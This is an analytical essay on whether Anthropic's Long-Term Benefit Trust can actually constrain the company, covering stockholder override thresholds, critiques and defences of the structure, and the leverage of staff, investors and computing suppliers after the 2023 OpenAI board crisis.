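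The trust may therefore have more influence through the directors it has already chosen than by intervening in a dispute. A director who knows that the trustees can remove her has a reason to consider their likely view. Fan and Nguyen call this a "shadow governance" effect and regard it as a risk, because it encourages communication outside formal channels. The structure's defenders see it as close to the purpose of the design. Anthropic wrote that a majority of directors would be accountable to the trust as well as to stockholders, so they would balance the two sets of interests.

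Anthropic's leaders considered releasing Claude to the public in spring 2022 and decided against it, as Toner's October 2023 paper had noted. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer at the company, told Vox that it had built something as capable as ChatGPT by May 2022 and kept it back because "we didn't feel we could do it safely". The episode supports the defenders' view of Anthropic's leaders. But the trust did not yet exist, so the episode is not evidence of how the structure would perform if those leaders wanted to launch a model and somebody else had to stop them.

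### What the argument assumes about trustees and investors

The argument depends first on the trustees' judgement. They have to recognise a dangerous decision, often from technical evidence, and then choose directors who will recognise it too. Anthropic picked trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but all five were running other organisations and only Christiano was an AI safety researcher. He resigned before taking a US government post in April 2024, and nobody had replaced him by the end of May.

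Fan and Nguyen see such turnover as a serious weakness. New trustees may interpret the long-term benefit of humanity differently from their predecessors and will know less about past disputes. Directors who dislike what the trustees want could wait for new ones. One-year terms make waiting easier, although Morley and colleagues defend them as a way for trustees to review each other often.

Nobody outside the trust can easily correct a decline in its quality. The trustees choose their successors, which protects them from investors but could also let a complacent group keep appointing people like themselves. Consulting Anthropic's chief executive about new trustees could make this worse, because the trustees may one day need to restrain him. Defenders of the structure have to assume that the trustees will listen to him but decide for themselves.

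Investors have to cooperate as well. They bought their stock knowing about the company's public purpose, and Daniela Amodei told Vox that if investors cared only about returns, "we just might not be the right company for them". Paul Rubillo, who invested in the Series C round, told TheWrap that he saw "some level of security" in the trust, but admitted that the situation was new to everyone. Both made these comments when the trust had not cost investors anything, and investors' attitudes might change after a delayed launch or a dismissed chief executive.

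Anthropic would also need new investors, who have made no promises and can refuse to invest. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit research group, thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's. But he told TIME that Anthropic's overwhelming priority was to keep up with the leading companies, and he expected its directors would have to consider a large technology company's terms if it ran short of money. Trustees could address this only by choosing directors who would rather fall behind than accept such terms. Colson thought no corporate structure was adequate for governing AI, and he wanted binding regulation.

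Existing stockholders can override the trust. One way to do so requires 75 percent of the voting stock, excluding Class T, until a year after the trust reaches its full power, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Anthropic presented the override as a precaution in case its experiment went wrong. Morley and colleagues were more direct, calling it a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions.

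An academic paper covered by Fortune (2026) identifies the override as the key difference between the two companies. It concludes that Anthropic has the better model but has not resolved the tension between its mission and its investors. If the paper is right, investors accept the trust partly because they have a way to end it.

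## The case that stockholders can override the trust

In autumn 2023 Anthropic and its lawyers disclosed the stockholder override but did not say how large a majority it required. Some people in the safety community came to suspect that investors could use the override to get rid of the trust as soon as it became inconvenient.

### What people asked after the OpenAI crisis

On 1 December 2023, nine days after Altman got his job back, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz published the article on Anthropic that TheWrap carried. The crisis at OpenAI led him to ask, "Can we trust the structure?", and he mainly feared another upheaval. He noted that two of the trustees, Christiano and Robinson, had ties to effective altruism, as did some of the directors who had dismissed Altman. He also thought Anthropic's directors "won't easily forget those who nominated them". But he expected Anthropic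 to be more stable than OpenAI.

Others drew the opposite lesson from the same week. Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar, wrote in the Harvard Business Review that December that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive", because companies like OpenAI need so much cash. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites his article as an example of the standard criticism that the people guarding the mission will give way to investors. In an Economist article that TIME quoted in May 2024, Toner and McCauley applauded companies' sincere efforts to regulate themselves but predicted that the pressure of huge profits would make those efforts unenforceable. They wanted governments to step in.

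The objection that stockholders could override the trust rested on what Anthropic and its lawyers had published before Altman's dismissal, so it owed little to the OpenAI crisis. Effective altruists had worried about Anthropic's stock even earlier. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, they wondered who would end up with the $500 million of Anthropic shares it had bought. They could not tell, because that depended on governing documents that Anthropic had not published.

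### Stein-Perlman's post of May 2024

Zach Stein-Perlman made the objection in detail in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on AI Lab Watch, his website tracking what AI companies do about safety. He used public sources: Anthropic's announcement of the trust, the article by its lawyers, and Vox's report.

Stein-Perlman's main evidence was the amendment clause, which in Anthropic's words let "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders override the trustees. He argued that stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who knew that investors could abolish the trust would have a reason to avoid upsetting them.

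The severity of the threat depended on the size of the supermajority and on who held the votes, and neither was public. Stein-Perlman thought that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control a large fraction of the shares. If so, the investors with the most money at stake could easily reach the threshold, whatever it was.

He was also puzzled by the lawyers' statement that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, could "enforce" the trust. "I don't know what this means," he wrote. It might be harmless, or it might give investors another way to control the trustees.

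The Trust Agreement would have settled much of this, but Anthropic had not published it. The company also had not said who was on the board or the trust, or whether the trust had elected the director whom Vox had expected it to choose in autumn 2023. Stein-Perlman could think of only one good reason to withhold something as simple as a percentage, which was that the terms were weak and would make Anthropic look bad. He suggested that an auditor could read the agreement and publish an opinion if Anthropic did not want to release the text. He objected only to the secrecy. He did not claim that the trust should be as powerful as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need power over it.

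The argument from secrecy was the weakest part of the post. One commenter suggested that the trust's terms might be strong, and that Anthropic might be keeping them quiet to avoid alarming investors and staff who had just watched OpenAI's board nearly destroy a company. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted that the trust was independent and that some investors disliked it. A company that boasts about a strong trust has little reason to hide the details, and it could be boasting in general terms because the details are less impressive. Another commenter had often asked Anthropic's staff to clarify the company's commitments, and reported that staff were not allowed to. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic engineer who had spoken to Vox, told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more about its governance.

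Readers also argued about the word "powerless". One thought it a huge overstatement, since a power with legal and political limits is still a power. He would have called the trust powerless only if investors could trivially overrule it, for example by a simple majority, and he put the chance of that below 5 percent. Another asked whether he would call OpenAI's board powerless to remove Altman, since it had the legal authority but failed in practice.

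The first commenter replied that the board had been unlucky. In the days after the dismissal, prediction markets had put the chance of Altman's quick return well below 90 percent, and often below 50 percent, so the board might have won under slightly different circumstances. His opponent answered that the odds reflected only what traders knew. If the board was always going to lose because of Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, and traders did not realise this, the odds would have looked the same. This is a good answer, so the prices are poor evidence either way. The opponent suggested a longer title, that the trust might be "as powerless as OpenAI's was". That version is easier to defend, but it changes the question to what happens in a crisis, which cannot be determined from the wording of the amendment clause.

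### What the certificate of incorporation requires

Stein-Perlman then ordered Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. On 12 June 2024, a day after it arrived, AI Lab Watch published the thresholds.

Under the certificate, stockholders can approve a change to the trust's powers through either a group vote, in which three sets of stockholders must each agree, or a combined vote, in which all the voting stock counts together. The thresholds for both votes rise one year after the trust's power is fully phased in. Stein-Perlman dated the end of the phase-in to November 2024, so the higher thresholds applied from November 2025.

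| Who must approve | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Group vote (all three groups must agree)** | | |
| Voting common stock held by the founders | A majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| All other preferred stock with votes | A majority | At least 75% |
| **Combined vote** | | |
| All stock with general voting rights | At least 75% | At least 85% |

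Investors receive preferred stock in funding rounds, and Series A is the stock from the first round. The certificate leaves non-voting preferred stock out of every count. It also leaves the trust's own Class T stock out of the combined vote, so the trustees cannot help defeat a proposal against them. A reader who later paid for the March 2025 version of the certificate found that the same thresholds apply from November 2025.

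Anthropic had described the requirement as a supermajority that grew over time. This is true of the combined vote, but until November 2025 the group vote needed only simple majorities. Stein-Perlman thought that if Anthropic's description referred to this clause, it was "odd and misleading". The Series A threshold fell slightly, from a majority to at least 50 percent, which allowed an exact tie to pass.

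The certificate contains a second obstacle, which Anthropic had not mentioned. AI Lab Watch reported that amending the section on the trust also requires the approval of at least 75 percent of the board. On a full board of five, that means four directors, so two directors elected by the trust could block an amendment. The trustees could also replace a director who seemed likely to support it. Stein-Perlman concluded that the rule would give the trust "tons of protection" against changes to the certificate.

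Morley and colleagues described a single set of procedures for changing the certificate, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, as could the trustees and directors until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also act alone. But if the certificate requires four directors out of five, stockholders cannot amend it alone once the trust has filled its seats, unless the trust's own directors support them. That would be hard to reconcile with an override that works without the trustees.

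One possible explanation is that stockholders can change the Trust Agreement by their vote alone. They could then change who controls the trust that holds the Class T stock, or what the trustees may do with that stock, without changing the stock itself. Stein-Perlman suspected something like this and expected most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from the unpublished agreement. Fried and Reiter write more definitely that a supermajority of stockholders can terminate the trust and remove the directors it elected, though their paper acknowledges that the full details are not public.

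Stein-Perlman concluded from the certificate that all his concerns still stood "in some form", though he counted finding nothing bad as a small point in Anthropic's favour. He dropped one suspicion, that Anthropic could disable the trust by rewriting the article on the board's composition, because another clause seemed to prevent it. He warned that he was not a lawyer and would probably miss a well-hidden loophole.

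A later change limited the power of the trust's board majority. By March 2025 the certificate provided that some decisions, listed in a separate agreement with investors, might need the support of either the investors' director or at least 61 percent of the board. The trust's three directors made up only 60 percent of a five-member board, so they could not make those decisions without one of the other two. Anthropic has not published the agreement, so it is unclear whether the list includes dismissing the chief executive. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, also notes that some board decisions need a supermajority and that this dilutes the trust's control.

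### How a vote might have gone

Whether stockholders could have reached these thresholds depends on who held the voting stock. After Stein-Perlman raised the possibility of Amazon and Google forcing a change, Israel told TIME that neither company held voting stock. Israel also said that Series B stock, much of which FTX had originally bought, was non-voting. The UK government's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, from a review of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, partly confirms the claim about Amazon, describing its first $4 billion investment as convertible into non-voting equity in certain circumstances.

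The rest of the ownership before the listing is mostly undisclosed, but figures from 2026 allow a rough estimate of the founders' share. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of the seven co-founders on 30 September 2026. If 245 million shares are about 2 percent of the company, the seven founders together own about 14 percent.

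Fortune (2026) reports estimates that Amazon owns a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic, worth $135 billion to $160 billion at a $965 billion valuation. It also values Google's stake at about $135 billion, or 14 percent. So we can suppose that of every 100 shares, the founders hold 14, Amazon 16, Google 14, and other investors and employees 56.

Amazon's and Google's 30 shares have no votes, which leaves 70 that do. The founders hold 14 of those, or 20 percent, and the other voting stockholders hold 80 percent. A combined vote has needed 85 percent since November 2025, so it would fail if the founders opposed it, even if all the others supported it.

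The result changes if Amazon and Google can vote. The founders then have 14 votes in 100, and the other 86 are just enough to pass the proposal without them. The founders can block a combined vote on their own only if they hold more than 15 percent of the votes, or more than 25 percent under the lower approval threshold that applied before November 2025.

| Assumption | Votes in total | Founders' share | Everyone else's share | Could the others reach 85%? | Could they reach 75%? |
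| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Google have no votes | 70 | 20% | 80% | No | Yes |
| Amazon and Google can vote | 100 | 14% | 86% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Google and 20 of the other 56 shares have no votes | 50 | 28% | 72% | No | No |
| Amazon and Google have no votes, and 5 of the founders' 14 shares do not vote yet | 65 | 14% | 86% | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows show how much depends on unknowns. Stein-Perlman found that only some Series C stock carried votes, and he could not tell which investors held it. It is also unclear how much voting stock employees held. Financial Express' figures for the founders include some stock options and undelivered shares, which may have had no votes before the listing. Dario Amodei's figures also include shares he votes on other people's behalf.

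The group vote gives the founders more control, because it cannot pass without their consent. The earlier rule required a majority of their stock, which four of the seven would have held if their holdings were as equal before the listing as they were in September 2026. Since November 2025 the vote has required 75 percent of their stock, which takes six founders, because five hold only about 71 percent. Any two founders could therefore block a group vote, as could holders of more than half the Series A stock. Some Series A investors, including Tallinn, had invested out of concern about AI safety, but how much of the stock they still held is not public.

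On these figures, outside investors probably could not have overridden the trust against the founders' wishes once the higher thresholds applied. Before then, they might have done so through a combined vote, although they would still have needed four directors to change the certificate. An override would be much more realistic with the founders' support. It would take six founders, half the Series A stock and three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock. In a combined vote, the founders would need 45.5 of the other 56 shares, or about 81 percent.

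The trustees would be most exposed in a dispute with Anthropic's own leaders, if investors took the leaders' side. Stein-Perlman had pictured the threat coming from investors. In the dispute over releasing a model, a founder who wants to launch and an investor who wants revenue would be on the same side. A group vote would then depend on whether two founders were willing to defend the trust against the other five. These calculations apply only to the period before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, which changed who votes on what.

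### Who may enforce the Trust Agreement

Stein-Perlman had worried that stockholders' right to enforce the trust was a second way to override it. A commenter with some knowledge of trust law offered a more innocent explanation, that a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the agreement has to name someone else who can go to court to enforce it. Morley and colleagues noted that Delaware's statute on purpose trusts allows this. The commenter thought that Anthropic and its stockholders could probably stop the trustees from straying from the trust's purpose, but did not know whether they could also dissolve the trust.

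The requirement to have held enough stock for long enough may be meant to keep out corporate raiders. Another commenter imagined an investor who thinks Anthropic's caution is costing it money, so she buys a large stake, gets rid of the people responsible, and sells once the price rises. A minimum holding period would make this plan slower and riskier.

Stein-Perlman later softened his view after someone independent of Anthropic told him that the enforcement clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He called this good news but had not verified it and remained somewhat suspicious. After looking further into who held the stock, he said tentatively that the thresholds for a stockholder vote seemed "super reasonable", though Amazon's and Google's investments still confused him. He still asked Anthropic to announce important changes to the trust promptly,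 and to publish the Trust Agreement or let someone he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns.

Even if the independent adviser was correct, a right to enforce the rules is broad if the rules are broad. Stockholders who disliked a decision could argue in court that the trustees had neglected the profit half of their duty to balance profit against the mission. A judge might well reject the claim, since the duty leaves so much to the trustees' judgement, but a lawsuit would still take up their time and attention. Only the text of the Trust Agreement can show whether it protects them from such claims.

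### Is the override a flaw or a safeguard?

Morley and colleagues saw the override as a failsafe and thought a novel arrangement needed some flexibility. They argued that the thresholds should rise because Anthropic would learn from experience how well the trust worked, and would need a firmer commitment to it as the technology grew more powerful. On this view, a low threshold in 2023 was a sensible precaution because the five trustees were untested and would choose their own successors.

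Some people who shared Stein-Perlman's concerns agreed that the trustees needed a check. One commenter called the idea reasonable but did not want two technology companies to apply it, and would have preferred a rule requiring many independent people to agree. The commenter proposed giving each stockholder votes in proportion to the square root, or the logarithm, of their shares. Under a square-root rule, an investor with one million shares would have 1,000 votes, while 100 employees with 10,000 shares each, the same total, would have 10,000 votes between them. The commenter thought employees and former employees would probably care more about safety than Amazon would, and that investors might still trust them because these stockholders also had money at stake.

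The commenter also saw that a large investor could split its stake among shell companies to collect more votes. To prevent this, the rule would have to cancel the votes of any share that changed hands, which would be awkward for a company planning to sell its stock to the public. Anthropic's group vote, in which founders, early investors and later investors must all agree, serves some of the same purpose more simply.

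Fried and Reiter made the most developed defence of an override two years later, in the paper that Fortune covered. They studied investor-funded companies in which people whom investors cannot replace decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They found only three: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own members and protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the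 territories Israel controls. The board's decision had therefore harmed investors and led to the permanent sales it was meant to prevent.

Critics usually worry that such guardians will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much. They think OpenAI's directors did so in 2023, when they nearly wiped out the investors and still failed to remove Altman. The stockholders' power to override Anthropic's trust, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", makes this less likely. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's trustees "don't want to be thrown out" and would back off if investors strongly objected to their plans. He said they could push the company in a certain direction, but not too far.

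Stein-Perlman had described almost exactly this effect in 2024. Both he and Fried expect the threat of removal to restrain the trustees without being carried out. They differ over whether that is good because they disagree about which mistake to fear more. The override is a safeguard if the worst outcome is that a handful of unaccountable people wreck a valuable company for nothing, but a flaw if the worst outcome is that Anthropic releases something catastrophic because the trustees were afraid to object. Fried and Reiter concede that the override reduces the trustees' power to achieve their mission and makes it more likely that they will do too little.

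Fried and Reiter's evidence for the danger of directors doing too much is thin, since it comes from only two companies. They say that OpenAI may well have become less safe, partly because researchers such as Sutskever and Murati later left. But nobody knows how safe it would have been if the directors had done nothing, and Sutskever had wanted Altman gone before the crisis began. The Ben & Jerry's case is clearer, but the directors there were fighting over a political boycott, and an ice cream company doesn't pose a catastrophic risk. Fried also discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

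The defence also assumes that investors can use the override when they need it. Gioino's headline describes Anthropic's mission as one that "Wall Street can veto", but the rough figures above suggest that outside investors already needed the founders' help to use the override when she wrote. If so, it protected investors less than Fried supposed, and it also threatened the trustees less as long as the founders supported them.

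Fried and Reiter do not conclude that the public can rely on Anthropic's arrangement. They advise regulators not to expect many companies to appoint guardians voluntarily, at least without an override that weakens the guardians. They also think that one or two guarded companies would do little good, because competitors without guardians would take the opportunities those companies gave up. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's version had not yet been tested, and that other companies might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

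## The case that staff, investors and computing suppliers decide, whatever the charter says

Investors who want to override Anthropic's trust have to win a vote. OpenAI's directors were forced to reinstate Altman in November 2023 without an investor vote. The bylaws let them dismiss him, and no investor could remove them, but OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, which supplied its computing, wanted him back. If disputes like this usually end the same way, the voting thresholds in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation matter less than who can withdraw their labour or computing.

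*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, makes the most developed version of this argument. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in writing about publicly traded companies. They imagined a bidder who offers a high price for a company because he plans to make it dirtier and more profitable. A stockholder with a few shares knows her choice won't decide the outcome, so she sells even if she would rather the company stayed clean. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and drop the company's social commitments before a bidder can.

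*Amoral Drift* gives a different explanation for AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary stockholders but gave stock to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who were hard to replace. Unhappy engineers have more leverage than unhappy investors, who can complain or sell, because engineers can stop the company from working. The chapter's account of the OpenAI crisis is presented as speculation.

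Others had reached similar conclusions. Bloomberg Law observed at the time that the crisis had given employees an unusual role in corporate governance. Toner and McCauley drew on the same experience when they called for governments to step in.

A reader commenting on AI Lab Watch's post about the trust thought that a pause of months or years would amount to leaving the race to build artificial general intelligence. The reader expected Google and Amazon to have more power over that decision than employees or trustees, because otherwise the two companies would not have invested. Another reader replied that the investors might think a pause was unlikely, and that people often put money into companies they know could fail. The reply is persuasive, because the investments don't show that Google and Amazon have control.

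Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's crisis would have happened if its directors had answered to people with money at stake. But their other example, Ben & Jerry's, supports the view that whoever controls the business usually wins. In late 2025 its new parent company changed the bylaws to impose a retroactive nine-year term limit, forcing out the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court, so a judge may yet decide that their legal rights outweigh the parent's control.

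### Staff who can leave together

An employee who resigns alone in protest loses her colleagues and her project. Microsoft largely removed that deterrent by promising jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so about 700 people could sign a letter threatening to leave without giving up either. They also had little reason to fear unemployment, because skilled AI developers were scarce. But nobody had to act on the threat, and we don't know how many of the signatories would have left.

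Anthropic's staff could make the same threat. A group of researchers founded the company after leaving OpenAI together. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told prospective stockholders that it might fail to keep key staff. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all have reasons to hire them.

Anthropic's staff might find it harder to move together than OpenAI's would have in 2023, though. Microsoft already had licences to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI's staff could have hoped to continue much of their work there. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, but that doesn't by itself give them the right to develop it. A team that moved to one of them would probably have to start again on another company's models. Staff would also find it harder to agree on a new employer with several to choose from.

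### Stock whose value depends on the outcome

Most employees have reason to want their company to be careful, because they lose their jobs if it fails. *Amoral Drift* points out that stock weakens this caution, especially for people who could find another well-paid job within days. OpenAI's staff had few chances to sell their stock, and after Altman's dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of planned purchases and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back, employees could sell to Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier.

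Anthropic's staff have much more money at stake. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round* reported before the listing that Anthropic would be worth about $1 trillion at the top of its proposed price range, or about $1.4 trillion counting employee stock options, restricted shares and stock reserved for matching charitable donations. The $400 billion difference, 29 percent of the larger figure, is a rough guide to what employees stand to gain, though it leaves out shares they already own and includes stock that will go to charities. Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* put the larger total at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, which would make the difference smaller.

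Israel National News (2026) reported that Anthropic then sold its stock at $83 a share, above the proposed range, and that the price rose by about 18 percent on the first day of trading. Employees can now follow the price of their stock minute by minute, so they would immediately see what a dismissal cost them. Over time, the listing may also weaken this effect, because staff who have sold their shares have less to lose from a falling price and can more easily take a principled position for or against the chief executive.

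Planning to give the money away doesn't remove the incentive. An employee who has promised half her stock to charity still wants a high share price, and may feel less guilty about wanting it.

### Computing, money and customers

According to *Amoral Drift*, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Microsoft did not need to make that threat in November 2023, because OpenAI's directors were already dealing with it as an investor, a computing supplier and a company offering to hire OpenAI's staff.

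Anthropic divides these roles among more companies. The table combines figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* and Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?*. In the private placement, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of stock alongside the listing.

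| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Stock in the private placement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | $10 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 | None |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | $1 billion |
| SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | None |

Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or $37 billion a year. This is the largest annual sum among its computing deals with a known schedule, compared with a minimum commitment to Amazon that averages $11 billion a year. SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, is therefore one of Anthropic's most important suppliers.

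The other buyers in the placement were Nvidia with $10 billion, AMD with $2.5 billion, Broadcom and Micron with $1 billion each, and TSMC Partners with $500 million. All of them make chips or parts for AI computing, so they profit when Anthropic buys more computing. They received Class N stock, which has no votes on general matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling stock to the public, describes the holders of this stock as mainly strategic business partners. Amazon's economic stake is about 9 percent, according to Hindustan Times, well below the estimates in the mid-to-high teens that Fortune had reported.

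Votes matter less to a company that controls something Anthropic needs. Sales of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

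But a supplier that cut Anthropic off would also lose one of its largest customers. Anthropic runs chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as a shared pool, so it could move some of its work elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) explains that it couldn't move everything quickly, because customers already want more computing than it has. Anthropic depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI did on Microsoft, but it depends heavily on its suppliers as a group, and they all want it to grow.

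Anthropic's spending commitments probably restrain its directors more than any threat from a supplier. At the end of 2025 the company had $54.6 billion in computing commitments that it could not cancel. By early 2026 its long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion, and in November it reported about $895 billion in purchase and lease obligations. The three totals may not count the same things, but different definitions could not explain such large growth.

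Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity, about one and a half times its annualised revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Most of this revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, while many of the costs are fixed. Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A director who wants to delay a model's release by three months has to consider how the company will pay its bills, even if Google and Amazon put no pressure on her.

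Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Its own share of the public offering was about $79 billion, and the private placement added $26 billion, for a total of about $236 billion before taxes and fees. That is roughly a quarter of its obligations, so it could afford a delay of a few months without asking investors for more, but probably not a pause of two years.

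### A board that does not explain itself

OpenAI's staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who had given them one sentence of explanation. Fried and Reiter report that on Sunday 19 November the four remaining directors sent employees a memo calling the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission". The memo showed how strongly the directors felt but gave no evidence. The next day, most employees signed the letter.

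*Amoral Drift* suggests that the nonprofit's directors were too far from the company's daily work to foresee how employees and Microsoft would react. Anthropic's trustees may be just as distant, especially if they have demanding jobs elsewhere. The directors they elect should be closer, since they sit on the board with Anthropic's leaders and hear from stockholders.

Anthropic's certificate doesn't prevent a board from explaining itself badly. Directors of a listed company also have reasons to say little, because stockholders may sue over a careless statement. But poor explanation is the easiest of the OpenAI board's problems to fix, because directors can gather evidence, prepare an account of it and decide who will run the company before they vote.

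### Five days after a dismissal

Suppose the dispute over a model that could help make a biological weapon arises at Anthropic in 2027, and Amodei favours release. The directors elected by the trust, who are a majority of the board, decide they can no longer rely on what he tells them. Assume that no rule requires a larger majority to dismiss him.

The directors vote on Friday, after the stock market closes. Amodei loses his job but probably keeps his seat on the board, because the trust doesn't fill it. His sister still chairs the board. The directors need an interim chief executive that evening. The obvious candidates are Amodei's co-founders, and if all of them refuse, the directors have to choose a less senior executive or an outsider.

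On Saturday, employees ask what happened. The directors can release a detailed account of the test results and what Amodei told them, but some of the evidence may be too dangerous to publish, a problem that OpenAI's directors did not have. They could instead show that evidence to senior researchers and ask them to vouch for it. Meanwhile, competitors start trying to recruit Anthropic's best engineers.

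On Sunday, Google, Amazon and Microsoft want to know whether Anthropic will keep its commitments. They probably won't cut off Anthropic's computing, but one of them may offer to hire Amodei and anyone who follows him. Amazon has promised to invest up to $15 billion more under certain conditions, and its lawyers will check whether a change of chief executive affects those conditions. Amodei may not need a large company's money, because each co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price. The co-founders could start a new company, although it would have no models and little computing.

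If the share price fell by a fifth once trading opened on Monday, an employee with $5 million in stock would lose $1 million on paper, and a letter demanding Amodei's return would start to circulate. Anthropic's staff also have a legal option that OpenAI's staff lacked. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

By Tuesday the trustees have to decide whether to support the directors. At OpenAI nobody could replace the directors, so they negotiated their own departure. Anthropic's trustees can remove the directors they elected and appoint others, so the staff, founders and investors will all lobby this handful of people. The trustees have no stock to lose, which should help them resist, but they may decide that a company without most of its researchers can't serve the trust's purpose.

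If the seven co-founders stay united and the directors have offered only a vague statement, Amodei will probably be back by Tuesday night. If the directors persuaded senior researchers on Saturday and even two or three co-founders support the directors, many employees will have reason to wait, and the dismissal could hold. The result would depend mostly on what the co-founders thought of the evidence, which the directors could have found out on Thursday.

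### The case that Anthropic would be different

Anthropic's defenders can argue that its employees joined for its mission. In a letter to prospective stockholders, the founders called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization". People who joined because they fear dangerous AI may take a warning about a model seriously, even if doing so costs them money. They might also ask harder questions than OpenAI's staff did about why the directors acted.

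But employees who believe in the mission may also believe that Amodei is the best person to carry it out. OpenAI had a mission too, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the staff letter calling for his return. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, and people who joined during that growth may care less about safety than the first hundred employees did. The mission is likely to help the trustees only if they can show that the chief executive has departed from it.

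Sutskever's change of mind weakened OpenAI's board. Anthropic's seven co-founders trust each other, which makes that kind of split less likely. But, as with a stockholder vote, their unity protects the trustees only while the founders side with them.

The better argument for the trust is that it can avoid this kind of crisis. Employees rarely threaten to resign over the appointment of a director. If trustees choose independent directors over several years, those directors can ask for more testing, change the chief executive's incentives or prepare a successor without a dramatic vote. Willison, summarising a New York Times report, noted that members of OpenAI's board had been arguing for more than a year about who should replace departed colleagues. Anthropic's trust can fill its board seats without the chief executive's agreement.

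Acting quietly does not remove the financial pressure, since the directors still have to pay for computing. It also depends on trustees being willing to use their influence without being forced to. *Amoral Drift* cites studies suggesting that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as something like owners. Trustees who serve one-year terms may not come to think that way, though short terms also give them less time to become loyal to the managers they oversee.

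Anthropic could also change its employees' financial incentives. *Amoral Drift* proposes giving staff more stock if the company meets safety goals and less if it has accidents, with a body like the trust judging the results. An engineer who expected to lose stock after a dangerous launch would have a financial reason to listen to cautious directors. But safety is hard to measure, and some harms would appear long after the usual three-year period for such awards. Another idea is a low-interest loan that turns into stock if the company abandons its mission, which would dilute existing shareholders, but few investors would want to lend on those terms.

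### Facts that would favour either side

Any supplier or lender whose contract lets it withdraw when Amodei leaves has a practical veto over his dismissal, whatever stock it holds. The comparison with Microsoft in 2023 becomes much weaker if the contracts contain no such terms and Anthropic can move its work between suppliers within weeks. Directors could also be more patient if revenue caught up with the company's fixed commitments and left money to spare.

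Evidence about the staff is harder to get before a crisis. If directors delayed a profitable model against Amodei's wishes and employees accepted the delay, for example, that would support the defenders. An open letter that made the trustees back down would support the sceptics, as would large departures after a safety decision, particularly of people who had joined to work on safety.

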